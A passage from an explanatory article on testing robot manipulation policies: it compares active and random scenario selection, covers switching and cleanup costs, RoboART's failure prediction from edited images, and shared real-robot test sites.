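Demonstrations at observed failures and at predicted failures improved the chosen scenarios by similar amounts, but those at observed failures helped more elsewhere. The predicted failures were worse on average before retraining, so the worst scenarios weren't the best places for new demonstrations. Observed failures helped more possibly because they were more varied. Active testing spreads its trials out, whereas the lowest predicted scores may lie close together. On the pot task, most of the predicted failures were at the 1-inch height, where scores rose least.

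Most scenarios did not improve, and a few got worse. The experiment used one active run per task, so the size of the difference between strategies is uncertain.

### When changing the scene costs more than the rollout

Liao and colleagues count every trial equally, but moving a cup usually takes less time than adjusting a table or remounting a camera. Random testing can keep these slower changes to a minimum, because the operator can draw all 100 scenarios in advance and sort them by table height and camera view. The nine combinations then require only eight changes. An active search cannot be sorted this way because it chooses each scenario only after seeing the last result.

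Suppose an active search needs 70 trials to match 100 random ones. The first 30 are random, so the operator can sort them too. If the other 40 are spread evenly over the nine combinations, they require about 36 further changes. The search saves 30 minutes of rollouts but takes longer overall than random testing if each change takes more than 50 seconds. Choosing several scenarios at a time and sorting each batch would reduce the number of changes.

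*Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, the earlier method that Liao's group built on, includes the cost of a change in the acquisition function. It chooses which of several policies to run on which task, using

$$a=\frac{I}{\lambda c+1}$$

where *I* is the BALD score, *c* is the cost of switching from the current task and λ sets how much that cost matters. With λ = 1, a trial on the current task with *I* = 0.5 scores 0.5. A trial with *I* = 0.9 on a task that costs 2 to set up scores 0.3, so the robot stays where it is.

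The surrogate estimates how similar tasks are from their wording. It gives extra weight to verbs because ordinary language embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) put too much weight on nouns. Without this change, "pick up the cup" could be closer to "push the cup" than to "pick up the apple". The method runs each chosen pair of policy and task three times, and chooses at random 10% of the time.

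The experiments replayed published hardware evaluations of five policies on 81 tasks and four policies on 29 tasks, along with simulated evaluations. For the same evaluation effort, active selection estimated average performance clearly better than random selection, but its log-likelihood was only slightly better. The later experiment by Liao's group found a larger gain in log-likelihood. Here random and active selection used the same kind of surrogate, which supports the suspicion that part of the later gain came from the surrogate.

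On both hardware datasets, choosing a task and running every policy on it, as many experimenters already do, was generally more efficient than choosing each policy-task pair separately. The acquisition function scores only the next step, however, so the method can't plan an efficient sequence of several tasks.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

A tester can also try to rank conditions before setting any of them up. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, do this by editing photographs. Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

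1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary rollouts and use an image generator to change one condition, for example by adding a person or making the light blue.
2. Ask a vision-language model to choose the best of four edited versions, or to reject them all.
3. Feed the image to the policy's network and measure how far its internal representation is from those of ordinary training images.
4. Count the image as unusual if this distance exceeds a threshold. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, set the threshold so that about 35% of ordinary images exceed it.
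5. Predict a success rate equal to the share of edited images below the threshold.

If 80 of 100 images with blue light exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 20%. The method assumes that the policy fails in unfamiliar scenes.

Majumdar's group checked the predictions for two grasping policies in more than 500 real trials under twelve conditions: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person nearby and a different table height. For the first policy, the rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8 and the average error was 10 percentage points. For the second, the correlation was 0.7 and the average error was 19 points. With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points. The first policy's predictions were therefore about as accurate as this test could show, while the second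 policy's errors were too large for chance to explain.

In Majumdar's experiment, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, table height had the smallest effect. Training data may explain the difference, since Majumdar's policies had trained at a single table height, while Liao and colleagues' policy had trained on tables 1 and 3 inches high and was tested at a height between the two.

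To see whether the predictions were useful for retraining, Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where they predicted the worst performance. After retraining, success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and table. They did not collect the same amount of data in randomly chosen conditions for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from targeting the worst conditions.

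RoboART can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier cup that looks the same. Its image edits also leave shadows unchanged when the light changes and may show an added object differently in the two camera views. RoboART's list of conditions is fixed at the start, so it isn't a guided search. A tester could still use its predictions as a prior for Bayesian optimization, which would then correct them with real rollouts.

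### The time and danger of each failure

A failed rollout often takes longer to clear up than a successful one. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies* gives the example of spilled milk, though its own cost formula ignores it. Let a rollout with an ordinary reset take *r* minutes, let each failure add *c* minutes and let a share *q* of rollouts fail. The number of failures per minute is then

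$$\frac{q}{r+qc}$$

With *r* = 1 and *c* = 10, random sampling with a 20% failure rate finds 4 failures an hour, and a guided search with an 80% failure rate finds 5.3, only a third more. If each failure adds only one minute, random sampling finds 10 an hour and the guided search about 27. When cleanup takes most of the time, a guided search can hardly increase the number of failures found per hour, so its main benefit is finding different failures.

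Some failures also damage the robot or injure someone. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, the UR5e makes an emergency stop if, for example, it collides with an object, and each rollout was limited to between about 30 seconds and a minute. These measures limit the harm after a dangerous rollout has begun. A search for the worst margin looks for such rollouts, so the tester should exclude scenarios that could injure someone and replace breakable objects. If a glass vase is replaced with a foam one that looks the same, the tester can still see whether the arm hits it, although the foam vase will behave differently after the collision.

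The score also determines how dangerous the search becomes. On Liao and colleagues' scale, a robot that never moves towards the cup scores 0, and one that crashes into the table on the way could also score 0. A search for low scores would treat both alike. To look for collisions, the tester needs a margin that measures clearance or contact force.

Wear can bias a surrogate even when nothing breaks. Suppose a gripper's rubber pads wear smooth during a campaign, and the last 50 rollouts all use heavy cups. The surrogate would attribute the extra failures to weight. Repeating one reference scenario every 20 rollouts or so would reveal the change. Motors also need time to cool. *AutoEval*, an autonomous test system for real robot arms, pauses its robots for 20 minutes every six hours.

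Human scoring adds further errors. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, misjudging whether the gripper came within 5 cm of a block changes the score by half a point. Partly because scoring can be inconsistent, they gave their GP a minimum noise level, which made it learn faster. An operator who knows that the surrogate predicts a failure may also judge a doubtful grasp more harshly, so operators should not see the prediction until after scoring.

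### Shared test sites

Shared sites spread the cost of hardware over many users. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) let evaluators at seven institutions choose their own tasks and compare two policies without knowing which was which, and collected more than 600 comparisons. They chose this design because identical scenes are hard to reproduce across sites, where lighting, layout and even robots of the same model differ. In a guided search, the surrogate would have to include these differences as extra factors.

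Other sites standardize the task. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an online system for testing policies on real robots. RoboDojo combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones on three models of robot arm.

The online service armnet needs no operator for some tasks. In one, a policy pushes a button on a panel that records the push and springs back, so no one has to score the rollout or reset the scene. Each run consists of 20 rollouts. If all 20 succeed, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%, but running the policy again is easy. Few tasks reset themselves like this. If the robot drops a cup, for example, the cup has to be put back before the next rollout.

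These sites mainly let users submit policies. A guided search also needs to choose the object positions, lighting and camera view for each rollout, which requires a site that can arrange scenes on request.

*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a project with Hugging Face intended to provide 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots in 140 environments and to publish every rollout, including failures. At one minute each, that would allow 600,000 rollouts, or about 4,300 per environment. If the records include the full scene settings, testers could use them to train a surrogate before a new campaign, or to replay searches as Liao and colleagues did. Each new policy would still need some rollouts of its own, because it may fail in different settings.
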